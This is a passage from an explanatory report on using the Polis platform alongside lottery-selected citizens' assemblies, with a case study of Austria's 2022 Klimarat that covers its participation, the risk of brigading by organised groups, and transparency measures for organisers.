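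An organised group cannot change the sampled figure, but it can inflate the open one and demand that the company act on it. The company may also be tempted to quote whichever result it prefers. The best protection is to announce beforehand which result will decide the matter. The organiser should also publish the wording and dates of both votes, and keep the open result private until the sample has finished, since news that half the open participants support a rule could influence the sample. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 poll could have used this design. Separate figures for the matched sample and the ChatGPT users would have removed the doubt about whose votes produced the ranking.

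### Six ways to connect Polis to an assembly

Barry sets out six ways to combine Polis with an assembly chosen by lottery, three used before the assembly meets and three while it is working. For each, the table adds what an organised group could gain and what outsiders would need to see to notice this happening.

| What Polis is for | What an organised group could still do | What the convener should publish |
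|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assembly's topic | Put its own cause on the agenda | All proposed topics, their votes over time and the reason for the choice |
| Framing the topic | Make a side issue look central | The question before and after, and the statements that changed it |
| Choosing members from each opinion group | Form its own opinion group and gain reserved seats | The size of each group, its number of seats and any accounts removed |
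| Finding out what members think and what information they need | Influence which experts the organisers invite | The gaps identified and the experts invited to fill them |
| Letting the wider public join the discussion | Exaggerate support for an idea while members are deciding | Where participants came from and when they voted |
| Reviewing draft text | Vote down the passages it dislikes | Every draft, the votes on it and the members' reasons for changes |

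The first two uses give an organised group the most opportunity for influence. Assembly members can vote down a bad proposal, but they will find it hard to discuss a topic that never reached them. But Polis is also most useful for choosing and framing the topic, since an assembly of 100 cannot think of everything. Barry's example of choosing topics is a United Nations exercise with 30,000 young people in South and Southeast Asia. The organisers presented the most popular topics to governments as climate priorities. Barry warns against using Polis at the end of a process as a stamp of approval, which would give organised groups another opportunity for influence.

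Barry also suggests that people who take part in Polis could then opt in to the lottery. This has the same weakness as the French council's original plan. An organiser could avoid it by recruiting assembly members only through random invitations.

### Austria asks the public

Austria's 2022 climate assembly, the Klimarat, used Polis to review its draft ideas. Statistics Austria, the national statistics office, wrote to a random sample of people and chose 100 members and 20 reserves from those who registered, according to OEGUT's *Climate Assembly*. ecolecon.eu's *Climate assemblies* lists age, gender, education, region and income among the selection criteria. The first of six weekends drew 84 people.

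On the fourth weekend, the members wrote roughly 20 statements on each of five topics, such as housing and energy. The organisers put them on Polis from 27 April to 8 May and let the public vote and add statements. *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*, by Paice and Rausch, describes the consultation from the organisers' point of view. Austria's biggest tabloid put it on its front page, and between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part. They submitted 5,761 statements and cast about 833,000 votes.

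That is an average of only about 145 votes per statement. In the conversation on food, a typical participant voted on 73 statements out of nearly 1,500. Some members complained that friends had to vote on hundreds of statements before reaching the assembly's own. The organisers responded by labelling those statements "Climate Council" and, around the time of a national radio broadcast, temporarily moving them to the front of the queue. Both changes were understandable, but they also made the assembly's statements easier to target, because a group that wanted to vote them down would no longer have had to search for them.

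The organisers collected no demographic details, but web analytics placed about 3,500 of 6,267 users (56%) in Vienna, where only about a fifth of Austrians live. The activist who had launched the petition behind the assembly shared the conversations with supporters, and members sent them to friends. Such sharing was ordinary publicity, but it could look much like brigading in the voting data.

Austria is a rare case in which somebody checked for manipulation. The Computational Democracy Project's *The Klimarat in Austria* reports that, according to a custom analysis, the conversations were free of deliberate distortion by bots or coordinated behaviour. It does not explain the method or how small a campaign the analysis could have detected. The project also maintains Polis, so it had an interest in the result. However, the project published the voting data, so others can repeat some of the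 checks.

### What the open vote added

In all five conversations, Polis sorted participants into a larger group that favoured stronger climate measures and a smaller, more sceptical one. In the housing conversation, the groups had 904 and 357 members. Paice and Rausch warn that these sizes are not a reliable measure of national opinion, because people who wanted climate measures were probably more likely to take part.

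The assembly had a similar problem despite its lottery. Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Report of the Austrian 'Klimarat'*, surveyed the members and a separate sample of the public. At the start, 59% of members were very worried about climate change, compared with roughly a quarter of the public, and only about 4% were not worried, compared with 23%. Some members may have become more worried between accepting their invitations and answering the survey, but Praprotnik and colleagues concluded that critical people had been rather unwilling to join. They recommend selecting future members partly by attitude and doing more to persuade sceptics to take part.

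The open vote therefore supplied objections that the lottery had not. In the sceptical group on housing, 72% opposed making owners replace old heating systems, and 78% opposed penalties for owners who failed to carry out required climate-friendly renovations. The assembly had hardly any unworried members, so it needed to hear these objections, even though Polis could not show how many Austrians shared them.

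Many members barely used the information. They received a summary two days before the fifth weekend, then had one session of less than four hours to consider both the summary and detailed feedback from scientists. Several working groups concentrated on the scientists' feedback. Some members also doubted the results because nobody knew how representative the voters were. One working group did turn a cluster of the public's ideas into a recommendation, and facilitators reported that seeing the votes had helped some groups reach conclusions.

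Praprotnik and colleagues interviewed eight members of the assembly. The members liked the idea of involving the public, but all their reported comments on the online campaign were critical. They found the contributions far too time-consuming to read, and several wanted the assembly's own statements to stand out more. The eight were only about a tenth of the assembly, but their complaints match what the organisers heard.

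An organised group could have influenced the assembly mainly by getting its views into the summary. The staff who condensed 5,761 statements into a few pages probably had more influence than any campaign. To let outsiders judge both kinds of influence, the organisers would have had to publish their rules for choosing what went into the summary, the times they promoted the assembly's statements, and the date they switched from light to strict moderation. For each of the 93 final recommendations, they could also have listed which Polis results the members considered and what the members did about the objections.

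Paice and Rausch suggest running the open conversation much earlier next time, so that it can supply ideas and inform the experts' presentations. Assembly members would then have weeks rather than days to absorb the results. An earlier start would also give people more reason to manipulate the conversation, because an organised group could influence what the assembly discussed instead of only commenting on its drafts.
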